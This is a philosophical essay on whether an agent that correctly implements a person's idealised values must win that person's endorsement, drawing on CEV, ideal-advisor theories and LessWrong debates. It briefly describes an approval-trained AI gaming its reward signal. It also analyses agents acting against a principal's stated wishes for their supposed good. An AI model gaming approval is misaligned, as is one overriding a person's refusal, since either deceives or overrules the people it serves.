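# Must an Agent That Implements a Person's Values Produce Outcomes the Person Endorses?

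## The question and the terms it needs

When an agent acts on a person's behalf, we usually find out whether it went well by asking that person. This test becomes doubtful once the agent understands the person's values better than the person does. The agent might then act exactly in line with those values and the person might still reject the result. Does the rejection show that the agent failed? The question belongs partly to the philosophy of value and partly to artificial intelligence research, where some writers have proposed machines that would work out what people want and then bring it about.

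In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses what aim to give a very powerful AI. His proposal, also called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. An example from the essay shows where the difficulty starts. Fred faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows that the diamond is in box B.

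The helper has several options. Yudkowsky mentions advising Fred to ask for the other box, opening both so that he can look, simply handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower, slipping the diamond into box A when Fred is not watching, and letting him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. The one response he will not accept is that Fred asked for box A and got box A, so nothing can be wrong. He gives four ways of saying what is wrong:

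1. Box A disappoints Fred, and box B would have made him happier.
2. Fred will predictably regret having chosen box A, and would have been content with having chosen box B.
3. Fred wanted whichever box had the diamond in it, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was.
4. Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four complaints apply to the helper who hands over box A, so this case doesn't require choosing between them. The first concerns Fred's feelings, the second his later verdict, the third what he already wants when he asks, and the fourth what he would choose in a situation he is not in. In a slightly different story, only some of them might apply. Suppose the diamond attracts thieves, and Fred ends up wishing he had never seen it. When he asked, he wanted the box with the diamond in it, but he now regrets getting it. Whether he would have chosen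 it with better knowledge depends on whether that knowledge includes the thieves.

### What Fred says, chooses and wants

The principal is the person whose values an agent is meant to implement, here Fred. The implementing agent is the external system, human or artificial, that acts on those values, here the helper.

Stated values are what the principal says they want or care about now. Fred has told the helper that he wants a diamond and that he wants box A. The second request is based on the first plus a false belief. Revealed preferences are what the principal's choices suggest they want. An observer who saw Fred reach for box A but didn't know about the diamond would conclude that he prefers box A, or perhaps, if the boxes were different colours, that he prefers its colour.

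Idealised values are what the principal would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge, more time to think and fewer inconsistencies. Fred needs only one more fact. Yudkowsky calls Fred's actual choice his "decision" and what he would want if he knew that fact his "volition". In a later wiki entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky writes "want*" for what people would want under improved conditions. The asterisk is useful because a sentence such as "the AI gave him what he wanted" can be true in one sense of "want" and false in the other.

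The diamond example makes the step from stated to idealised values look easier than it generally is, because the story tells us what Fred actually wants. In a LessWrong discussion titled *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, one contributor objected that people often cannot say which of their values are terminal (held for their own sake) and which are instrumental (held for what they lead to). Perhaps people care about blue boxes because their ancestors could always exchange one for food at a jeweller's, and they have never heard of the diamond inside. It is then unclear whether a helper who gave them the diamond in a brown box would have served their values. The reply in the discussion was that the purpose of extrapolation, which means working out idealised values from actual ones, is to untangle such cases. That is a fair description of the task, but it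 does not settle which box the helper should bring. A participant who conceded the point still maintained that an AI does wrong to promote a person's extrapolated values while they conflict with the person's actual values.

### Endorsing and liking

Endorsement is the principal's considered approval of an outcome. It differs from liking the outcome and from putting up with it. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes but wishes she had never started likes something she does not endorse. A man who is glad, on reflection, that he went through painful physiotherapy endorses something he did not like. A tenant who has stopped complaining about the damp in his flat puts up with it without liking or endorsing it.

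A commenter in another LessWrong thread, *Why are we not starting to map human values?*, observed that optimising for what people like, whether or not they endorse it, leads to drugging them or to wireheading (stimulating the brain's reward system directly). Optimising for what people endorse, whether or not they like it, also seemed to the commenter to lead to a dystopia, in which people are miserable but approve of their lives. The commenter proposed aiming for both. That is a sensible goal, but it leaves open how to judge an agent that achieves only one. The dispute here is about endorsement, so a principal who dislikes an outcome but approves of it on reflection has no relevant complaint.

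### Necessary and sufficient

The endorsement requirement is the claim that an agent has not implemented a person's values unless the person endorses the outcome. It makes endorsement a necessary condition of success. People easily run it together with a different claim, that endorsement is sufficient:

- Necessity: if the agent has implemented the principal's values, then the principal endorses the outcome.
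- Sufficiency: if the principal endorses the outcome, then the agent has implemented the principal's values.

Someone can hold that a person's endorsement is necessary for the helper's success without holding that it is sufficient, or the reverse. Sufficiency is easier to refute. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and his helper gives him a well-cut piece of glass. Fred mistakes it for a diamond, thinks the matter over carefully, and approves. His approval doesn't make the helper's work a success, because he still doesn't have a diamond.

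The gap matters for AI because a system trained on people's approval has reason to supply the glass whenever glass earns the same approval, while a system aimed at their underlying values may hand them a box they did not ask for. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of a system trained on approval. Users press a reward button when the AI pleases them, and the AI might eventually fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own total reward.

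Whether endorsement is necessary for success is harder to judge. Suppose the helper hands over box B and Fred, annoyed at not getting what he asked for, shelves it unopened and keeps complaining. He owns the diamond he wanted but does not endorse the outcome. Someone who thinks the helper succeeded will say that Fred's values concerned the diamond, which he now has. A defender of the endorsement requirement can answer that Fred is complaining out of ignorance and would approve if he opened the box. But this answer changes the requirement from actual approval to hypothetical approval.

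The claim that endorsement is necessary is sometimes confused with the weaker claim that a person's rejection of an outcome is evidence of a mistake. Fred's dismay on opening an empty box A is excellent evidence that the helper got something wrong, but it does not follow that his dismay made the helper wrong. On one view, the mistake was that Fred ended up without a diamond, and his reaction only revealed it. Someone who holds this view will take a principal's rejection seriously nearly every time and still deny the endorsement requirement, because evidence can mislead.

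Yudkowsky's advice about ordinary life fits the weaker claim better than the stronger one. Between human beings, he writes, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He reasons that people are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their supposed good. These are good reasons to distrust anyone who claims to serve Fred over his protests, but because they concern the helper's failings, they leave open what to say about a helper who made that claim and was right. Yudkowsky adds that different precautions apply to genies, his stand-in for very powerful machines.

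### When the person approves

Fred's unopened box shows that the requirement has no fixed meaning until someone says when, and under what conditions, the approval has to come. Prior endorsement is approval that the principal gives before the outcome. Later endorsement is approval given after living with it. Hypothetical endorsement is approval that the principal would give under conditions that do not obtain, such as knowing where the diamond is. Four of the things the helper could do come out differently:

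| What the helper does | Prior endorsement | Later endorsement | Hypothetical endorsement (Fred knows all the facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Fred box A, as he asked | Yes | No | No |
| Tells Fred where the diamond is and lets him ask again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives Fred box B over his protest | No | Yes, once he opens it | Yes |
| Moves the diamond into box A in secret | Yes | Yes | Of the diamond, yes; of the secrecy, perhaps not |

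If prior endorsement is the test, the helper who hands over an empty box passes and the one who hands over the diamond against Fred's wishes fails. Few people would want that result in so simple a case. The second row suggests an obvious remedy: explain first, then act. This works here because the explanation takes one sentence and Fred will believe it. The last row is a separate matter, because Fred might be delighted with the outcome and still object to how the helper achieved it.

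Sometimes no outcome would win a person's later endorsement. Yudkowsky imagines someone who would reject a banana if he got one tomorrow and would complain indignantly if he did not. If success requires later endorsement, nothing the agent does about the banana can count as implementing his values. Perhaps that is right, because he has no settled values about the banana to implement. But it means that a failure to win endorsement can come from the principal rather than from a mistake by the agent.

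Hypothetical endorsement avoids both problems but weakens the endorsement requirement. Idealised values are by definition what the principal would want under improved conditions, so if the agent has worked them out correctly, the principal is bound, or very nearly bound, to endorse the outcome under those same conditions. The requirement then holds, but it no longer restrains the agent, and it offers nothing to the actual person dismayed by the result. For the requirement to have any force, the approval must come from someone closer to the principal as they are.

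### Two sets of plans

The LessWrong commenter TheOtherDave had that person in mind. In the thread on mapping human values, another commenter had described a CEV machine as a device that people could ask moral questions. They would not have thought of its answers themselves, the commenter said, but "once you see them, you definitely prefer them". TheOtherDave asked whether anyone had written up why an "unaltered me" should be expected to endorse the proposals that best carry out people's extrapolated volition. To him, this seemed to assume that what people endorse, what they desire and what they "actually want" in the CEV sense agree far more than they do in real human beings. In a later comment elsewhere on the site, he agreed that coherent, stable and self-consistent preferences would remove the worry, but said his own were nothing like that.

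The word "unaltered" is important in his question. The person may hear the proposal explained, but may not first become the wiser and more consistent self whose wishes the machine has calculated. In the terms above, he is asking about prior endorsement with an explanation.

The reply to TheOtherDave was that a more intelligent system can search far more possibilities than a human can. Nobody ten thousand years ago would have predicted bread, beer or cars, and modern people have come to like them all. This example shows that people can come to like things nobody foresaw, which TheOtherDave did not dispute. But failing to think of bread is different from hearing it described and rejecting it, and the people who now enjoy it are not the ones who would have had to consent. The example also concerns liking, and TheOtherDave pointed out that people like all kinds of things they would not have endorsed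 in advance, and some that they do not endorse even while liking them.

He then restated the matter with two sets. Set A contains the plans that maximise our values when implemented, and set B contains the plans we endorse when someone explains them to us. The claim that people will definitely prefer the CEV machine's answers once they see them amounts to saying that every plan in A is also in B. This is the necessity claim, applied to plans and prior endorsement. (Sufficiency would mean that every plan in B is also in A.) TheOtherDave granted only that at least one plan belongs to both sets.

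How much he conceded depends on the size of A. If A contains a thousand plans that serve people's values equally well, his concession could be true even if people would reject 999 of them. An agent could then choose only from the overlap and lose nothing. If A contains a single best plan, the concession is much larger than it sounds, because any overlap means that people would endorse that plan. If A also includes plans that serve people's values well but not best, some overlap is easy to believe in, but the plans people would accept may be among the worse ones in A. Insisting on their agreement would then mean settling for a worse plan.

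An overlap also doesn't help unless the agent looks for it, because a machine that searches only for plans in A won't favor the ones that are also in B. TheOtherDave declined to guess how often such a machine would find plans in both, saying that any technique with a real chance of finding something in A was too far outside his experience for him to have an opinion.

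## How idealised values are derived from a person's stated ones

TheOtherDave's set A contains the plans that best serve a person's values, so identifying those plans requires first working out what the values are. The person can't simply report them, because people have false beliefs, unfinished trains of thought and desires they wish they didn't have. A derivation of idealised values starts from these beliefs, thoughts and desires and tries to correct them.

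Yudkowsky calls the correcting procedure a "dynamic". It takes as input what the AI knows about Fred (perhaps a complete readout of his brain, perhaps a rough model of his mind) and about the world, such as which box holds the diamond. It then does what Yudkowsky describes as "something complicated" and outputs a verdict about what Fred would want. He acknowledges that calling a process a volition-extrapolating dynamic doesn't make it one, since someone could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

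In his later wiki entry, Yudkowsky lists three directions in which to extrapolate a single person: having more true beliefs, considering more arguments and assessing them properly, and having more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Fred, choosing between the boxes, lacks only a fact. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop after seeing a printout of their emotions, full of bitterness towards people who wear such shoes.

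An AI usually has to infer a person's desires from what they do, so the desires it starts with are already partly guesswork. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c to that person and β measures how reliably they choose well. They choose at random if β is zero and almost always pick the best option when β is large.

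This model treats mistakes as random noise, but people err systematically, and their choices alone don't reveal which were errors. A man who hated diamonds and knew that box A was empty would reach for it just as Fred does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, and giving more weight to choices made after longer thought. Doing so already idealises Fred a little before the dynamic starts.

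### The clauses of CEV applied to one person

CEV is a proposal about humankind, but most of its clauses also apply to Fred alone. The diamond case illustrates "knew more". Yudkowsky adds that Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant and bewildered when box A turns out to be empty. Supplying the missing fact then no longer gives a clear answer about what he wants. "Thought faster" covers cases where Fred has the facts but hasn't worked through them. For example, he plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

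Yudkowsky uses a harder case to illustrate "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he made up this justification and actually hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will outlast his belief in such beings and grow stronger over the years. It also works out that if Fred's hatred faded, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, although it is his decision.

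Three of Fred's attitudes conflict here: his hatred, his moral belief about hatred, and his wish to be free of it. The verdict follows the last two, but the clause does not always lead to mercy. If Fred came from a family that prized vendettas and wished he could hate Steve more wholeheartedly, making him more the person he wished he were would strengthen the plan. Steve could then be spared only through the other clauses, for instance if learning more about him or hearing better arguments changed Fred's mind.

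The phrase "had grown up farther together" concerns other people's influence. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell, partly because being around other people helps make people nice. When Fred is the only principal, his idealised values may therefore also depend on whom the imagined Fred grows up with.

The clauses about convergence and coherence mainly concern disagreement between people. Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. A similar weighing could apply within one mind, so Fred's settled conviction about killing would count for more than a passing rage.

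The two remaining clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means the dynamic must determine which desires Fred wants included before it uses them, and he would presumably leave out his hatred. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the dynamic to rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how well an extrapolation has gone. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them. Spread is unpredictability: the best the AI can say may be that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with the man who complains whether or not he gets his banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealised want to the present person, and how firm the steps were that led to it. It comes in grades:

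| Grade | How the present person relates to the want | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is their actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | They would readily agree if someone explained it | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred does not want Steve dead |
| Long | They find it incomprehensible | Fred's remote future self places enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons he cannot grasp |

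A person can be close to one idealised want and far from another. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI to have. The answer has distance, because Fred would need years of teaching to give it, and spread, because different possible Freds would probably write different AIs. But the present Fred would certainly not want a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

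By definition, a person would endorse a short-distance want in advance if it were explained to them. If an agent acted only on such wants, TheOtherDave's worry would hardly arise. When an agent acts on medium-distance wants, it can expect the person's approval only after a long education, and for long-distance wants it can't expect the present person's approval at all. Yudkowsky wants CEV to be slower to act on distant wishes than to heed distant warnings, but he doesn't exclude distant wishes from a person's volition.

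### Asking the improved self for advice

Philosophers had worked on this derivation before Yudkowsky, as a theory of what is good for a person. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition. On these theories, what is good for someone depends on what a better-informed version of them would recommend. Don Loeb, a critic of these theories, traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good should have some connection with what moves them and that people's motives improve when they understand the facts.

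The accounts differ in how they improve the person. Richard Brandt starts with existing desires and keeps those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Michael Smith asks what a fully rational version of the person would want them to do in their actual circumstances. For him, full rationality includes having coherent desires, and he expects fully rational people to converge in what they desire. In "Facts and Values" (1986), Railton, who also holds that a person's good must be able to engage them, defines that good as what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information, free of cognitive error and lapses of instrumental rationality.

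The repeated "want" is there for a reason. Call the improved Fred "Fred+". There are two ways to use him:

- Fred+ as a model: something is good for Fred if Fred+ wants it for himself.
- Fred+ as an adviser: something is good for Fred if Fred+, thinking about Fred's situation, would want Fred to want it.

Using Fred+ as a model for Fred gives absurd results, because improving Fred changes what he needs. Fred, lost in a forest, needs a map, a lesson and a second opinion, but Fred+ has no use for them because he already knows everything relevant. Smith's example is a squash player so angry at losing that he wants to smash his opponent's face with his racket. A fully rational version of him would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. If the actual player tries that, he may hit his opponent, so the sensible advice is to leave the court.

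A similar confusion arose in a LessWrong thread, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The opening post argued that nobody watches a film they already know, so people who knew more would stop wanting much of what they now want. One commenter replied that under CEV the improved selves say what their slower, less informed past self should want, rather than what they want now. The commenter might well recommend a film they had enjoyed without wanting to see it again. Railton makes the same distinction, and it answers the objection about films.

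A better objection in the same post is that a hunter who wants to be chief might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician, so perhaps there is nothing he "really" wants. Another commenter answered that if what someone wants depends on many circumstances, the question is harder but still has an answer, which has to cover each case. That works if the hunter has stable principles for dealing with different circumstances. If a different upbringing would have given him different principles, the objection applies to them too.

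### Whether anyone could be fully informed

To tell the hunter whether to take up mathematics, an adviser needs to know what both lives are like from the inside. Several philosophers doubt that anyone could know this. Connie Rosati argues that appreciating a life can require a particular character and outlook, and that no one person can have all the outlooks needed. For example, someone who fully understood devotion as the devout do and doubt as sceptics do would have to be both devout and sceptical.

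David Sobel objects that if some knowledge comes only from experience, the adviser must try out the lives one after another, and each changes how the next one feels. For example, a villager may be content partly because she has never seen anywhere else. An adviser who arrives after ten years in a city cannot find out what her life is like, and one who starts in the village will experience the city differently because of it. Sobel considers letting the adviser forget each life before trying the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubts that the adviser could then weigh the lives fairly. David Velleman adds that a fact's effect on people depends on how they represent it. A table of surgical death rates and a film of an operation can carry the same information and leave a patient with different wishes, so "vividly informed" does not describe a single state of mind.

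One reply is that an AI only has to predict what the fully informed self would say, not create that self. This doesn't help if no such self is possible, since there would be nothing to predict. A better reply is that most decisions need much less information. Learning which box holds the diamond, or that Fred would be horrified at having killed Steve, doesn't require living two whole lives. The objections are strong when the choice is between whole ways of life, which is also where people most disagree about what is good for them.

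Sobel also suggests that an adviser used to perfect understanding might see Fred's ordinary life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and decide that Fred would be better off dead. Railton's wording doesn't prevent this, because the adviser is already considering Fred's situation and finds it dreadful. Part of the explanation may be that people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and Fred's life looks like an enormous loss to the adviser. A designer could correct for that, but would have to make a value judgment about whether the correction removes a bias or overrules the adviser's honest opinion.

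Luke Muehlhauser had earlier recommended theories based on ideal preferences as a promising foundation for machine ethics, because human values are complex and hard to specify. He and Chris Williamson then considered Sobel's objections to a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for one person. They propose simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a parliament. No delegate would have to experience every life the person could lead, and a few delegates who wish the person dead would not necessarily get their way.

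The result then depends heavily on the voting rule. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one version of the parliament, in which delegates measure any deal against the prospect of a randomly chosen delegate becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of delegates would create a hell for the rest, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For the other delegates, the random draw is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The hostile 1% can therefore demand everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky is discussing a parliament that represents many people, but a parliament of Fred's possible selves would have the same flaw if a few of them were vindictive.

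### Two procedures, two verdicts

Even if a suitable adviser is possible, two reasonable procedures can give different results for the same person. Suppose Nadia, a pianist, must choose between touring and a teaching post. She wants fame, which favours touring, but would otherwise slightly prefer to teach. She also wishes she didn't want fame, but only because she believes that her grandfather abandoned his family to pursue it, when in fact he left for other reasons. It seems sensible both to tell Nadia the truth and to remove any desire she wishes she didn't have, but the result depends on the order. She will tour if she learns the truth first, because she will then no longer wish to lose her desire for fame, and teach if that desire is removed first.

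| | Truth first | Unwanted desires first |
|---|---|---|
| After one correction | She no longer minds wanting fame | She no longer wants fame |
| After both | She still wants fame | She knows the truth but has no desire for fame |
| Verdict | Tour | Teach |

Each procedure produces a Nadia who knows the facts, has consistent desires and is content with them. Correcting factual mistakes first is unsafe as a general rule, even though Nadia's wish rested on one. Fred, for example, may hate Steve so much that he treats every new fact as further evidence against Steve, and he might have to calm down before he could learn anything. Whoever chooses the order must judge which of a person's attitudes are distorting the others.

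The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that no neutral standard settles such judgements. He imagines a robot with a slot that contains the goal "maximise paperclips". Its designers could make it far more intelligent and check that the goal in the slot stayed the same. People have no such slot, and idealisation is supposed to derive their values from conflicting attitudes, so nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved the person's real values. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure and finds problems with each.

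The facts themselves may not single out full information as the right idealisation, because if knowing some facts doesn't settle what Nadia should want for its own sake, it is unclear why knowing all of them would. A fully informed self would also be very strange. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world he can't understand, and he feels drawn to happy puppies instead. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and enlightenment afterwards.

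The person's present attitudes could instead determine the procedure. Arbital takes this approach, using standards the person would endorse to separate valid arguments from ones that "merely change our minds". This would exclude, for example, a rotating spiral pattern that hacked the brain. But people's views about how to reflect can conflict, just as their other views can. Carlsmith also asks why wishes about desires should outrank the desires themselves, which is the ranking that saves Steve. And if present attitudes always settle how to reflect, nobody can be mistaken about it.

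The remaining option is to choose the procedure using the attitudes the person would have after idealisation, but this is circular, because those attitudes depend on which procedure is used. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the procedure used would exclude very few procedures. Someone who brainwashed Nadia into wanting only paperclips could easily make her grateful for it. Adding checks doesn't solve the problem either. If ten copies of Nadia thought for a thousand years and checked one another's every step, one could still ask why the procedure shouldn't use a hundred copies or a million years.

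Defenders of idealisation can reasonably reply that different procedures may converge in practice, although nobody has shown that they do. Vagueness may also be harmless, since some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so idealisation can rule out many options without identifying a single best one.

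Yudkowsky's pizza example shows how an agent might act when methods of idealising values only partly agree. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The agent could find out which topping they would choose from all three at once, which they would enjoy most, or what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. These methods may favour different toppings. The agent can also let the person choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned, which every method supports.

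Given this reply, idealised values can still guide an agent in cases like Fred's, where every reasonable procedure favours box B, but they don't produce a single verdict for Nadia. If an agent worked out that she should tour and she refused, she might be choosing which of two possible selves to follow, so her refusal would not show that she had misunderstood her own values. Carlsmith thinks such choices are the person's to make: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." An agent that made the choice for Nadia would be deciding something her values don't settle.

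### Whether preferences are the right starting point

Some critics object to using preferences as the starting point for extrapolation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference contains very little information, because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. People construct preferences from reasons and from values such as health, honesty or beauty. An agent that knows only the ranking cannot reliably extend it to new situations in ways the person would endorse. For example, if the agent knows only that Nadia prefers touring to teaching, it can't tell whether she would like to record albums at home.

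One proposal models decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. The weighing can fail when, for example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. An idealisation that always returns a complete ranking would then rank some options in ways the person's values don't determine.

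Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI could sometimes aim at "informed preferences", their term for something close to idealised values, but they call this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learned something. But values also drift, or change because someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, and in those cases neither the earlier nor the later preferences are necessarily better informed. They also think it is far from clear how to implement CEV or ideal-observer theories.

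Their alternative is to align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the person wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and let the person's values develop without manipulating them. It might also dissuade someone who wanted to harm another person out of anger. That would protect Steve without calculating what Fred would want after years of personal growth. But society would have to agree on what a good assistant does, and Fred might reject the standard it chooses.

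*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to idealised preferences. Economists and philosophers have tried to idealise preferences by correcting biases or setting aside choices made under addiction. But the idea of a preference doesn't determine what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice, so whoever idealises the preferences brings in those standards from outside. The paper recommends bringing them in openly, with "thick models of value" that specify what kind of thing a value is and how values relate to one another, while leaving people to decide which values to hold. An assistant using such a model might work out that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

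One method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants say what they would attend to in choosing a reply, such as kindness or support, and the method records this as the value. They are not asked to rank the possible replies. The aim is to get past slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what people care about when they face the decision.

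Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish improvements in a person's values from other changes. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain how to handle a conflict, as respect for the listener can explain when honesty should give way to tact. This is more informative than saying Nadia would want something different if she knew more. But someone still has to decide what counts as an omission, and Nadia's two idealised selves could disagree about whether her desire for fame was one. The paper describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so there is little evidence on how often such disagreements would arise.

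## Why a person may reject what their own values recommend

Nadia might refuse to tour because her values don't settle whether she should. The endorsement requirement faces a harder case when a person's values do settle the matter, the agent has read them correctly, and the person still says no. Two LessWrong commenters, TheOtherDave and eli_sennesh, argued about this. eli_sennesh began by claiming that an algorithm that works out people's values from their brains must arrive at a moral code they can endorse, and TheOtherDave didn't see why it must.

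### A test with no pass mark

eli_sennesh proposed an experiment. Researchers would extract the values of some volunteers and use them to work out, in private, what to do in a number of serious moral situations. The volunteers would then face those situations without having seen the answers. The extraction would pass if their decisions matched the predicted ones, or if they endorsed the predicted ones afterwards. TheOtherDave restated the proposal in four steps:

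1. Run the extraction procedure on a group G, which yields a set of values V.
2. Simulate a world optimised for V.
3. Show G a detailed record of the simulation, or question G's members about their preferences and compare their answers with it.
4. Decide from their responses whether to let a powerful system optimise the real world for V.

He worried that if the simulation was faulty, people could approve a wonderful simulated world and then get an awful real one. eli_sennesh answered that nobody needed to simulate a world, because a program could print what the AI would do in various situations. This makes the test easier to run but doesn't remove the worry, since a plan people like in general terms can still go wrong when someone carries it out.

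TheOtherDave said he had been stuck for years on the final decision. He predicted five reactions from the people in G:

- Some are delighted and want to start.
- Some acquiesce. They expected more of something they now hold sacred, but they don't feel entitled to argue with a computer.
- Some like the plan and want a detail changed, such as the colour of the bikeshed.
- Some are horrified that their values, combined with everyone else's, lead to a world without the thing they hold sacred.
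- Some shrug and ask when lunch is.

He then asked whether this would be a successful test. Nobody had said what result to expect, and he saw no reason to expect everyone to be delighted even if V were perfectly correct. eli_sennesh, who wanted active assent rather than acquiescence, at first treated the five reactions as the political problem of finding one plan for many people. But TheOtherDave had already granted that everyone in G would agree on V after enough reflection. He was arguing that they might not agree with it now. The same difficulty arises with a single person, who might give any of the five responses, perhaps depending on how the researchers put the question or whether the person has eaten.

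Comparing predicted decisions with actual ones also favors extractors that copy people's mistakes. Fred wants the diamond in box B but picks box A when asked to choose for himself, so an extractor that has correctly worked out what he wants fails this part of the test. A match is reassuring only where people already choose well, and they need the agent's help least in those cases.

### Removing mistakes and keeping approval

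TheOtherDave expected a person's approval to fall as the extraction of their values went deeper. His explanation relied on reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and their judgements about particular cases have corrected one another until they fit. People approach this state gradually: twenty minutes in a quiet room with good food and soothing music gets them some of the way, and ten or two hundred years would get them further. Designers have to choose how much reflection to assume. Assuming more removes more bad ideas, such as the wish that everybody should suffer as one has suffered. But it also makes the result more distant, in Yudkowsky's sense, from the present person, who is then less likely to approve of it.

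The following numbers are invented and describe one person:

| Reflection assumed | Mistakes removed | Chance that the present person approves | Average mistakes removed if the agent needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Twenty minutes | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ten years | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Two hundred years | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, assuming that a refusal changes nothing. An agent that needs approval does best by assuming ten years of reflection. For this agent, assuming two hundred years is hardly better than assuming twenty minutes, because the person nearly always refuses. An agent that acts without approval does best by assuming two hundred years. The endorsement requirement therefore affects how deeply a designer should idealise someone's values, as well as whether the agent may act on them.

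Approval falls at every step in the table, but it does not have to. Telling Fred where the diamond is corrects a mistake without lowering his approval. The smoker who wishes she had never started would presumably approve more of an agent that took her wish into account than of one that kept her supplied with cigarettes.

eli_sennesh also denied that people are generally unlikely to endorse smart ideas. Many ideas are hard to find but easy to evaluate, and the examples given were life extension and marriage for romance. This is a good point about search. A combination lock can take hours to open by trial and error, although anyone can see at once when it has opened. A plan that took an AI a century's worth of thinking to find might likewise take a person a minute to accept.

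But TheOtherDave has the stronger argument, because his claim requires only that people would reject some good plans. The examples are also less helpful than they look, because the ideas in them seem easy to evaluate mainly to people who already accept them. Parents who arranged their children's marriages had generally heard of marrying for love, and many thought it a foolish way to start a household. Some people who hear about life extension don't want it.

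eli_sennesh also hoped that a well-built AI would understand that people prefer gradual transitions. TheOtherDave replied that he was asking whether people would endorse the result, not how quickly the AI would bring it about. He is right that these are separate questions. A devout woman who is horrified by a world without religion will not feel better on learning that it will take eighty years to arrive. But the pace of change is part of a plan, and if someone values continuity, an abrupt plan may not have been the best one for them in the first place. Going slowly answers people who object to the upheaval and leaves the objection to the destination untouched.

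eli_sennesh eventually agreed that this was a real and open problem, and offered a new example. An AI might propose to make everyone a moral exemplar, and people who secretly like being sinful, without endorsing it, might turn the offer down. It is a slightly odd example of failed endorsement. These people may well approve of the plan on reflection and refuse because they would miss their sins. Someone who counted their refusals as considered disapproval would misunderstand them.

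### Five causes of the same refusal

Ruth runs the bakery her father founded. An agent concludes that selling the bakery and moving to her daughter's town would best serve her values. The agent describes the plan, and she says no. At least five things could explain her answer.

Ruth may be missing information. For example, she might reject a sale because she thinks it would put her staff out of work, when the buyer has promised to keep them on. The agent can correct that in a sentence, but other gaps are much wider. Yudkowsky's idealised person knows everything the AI knows, and the more the AI knows, the smaller the share Ruth could take in during a conversation. People could therefore reject more recommendations for this reason as AIs become more capable, even if the AIs explain themselves well.

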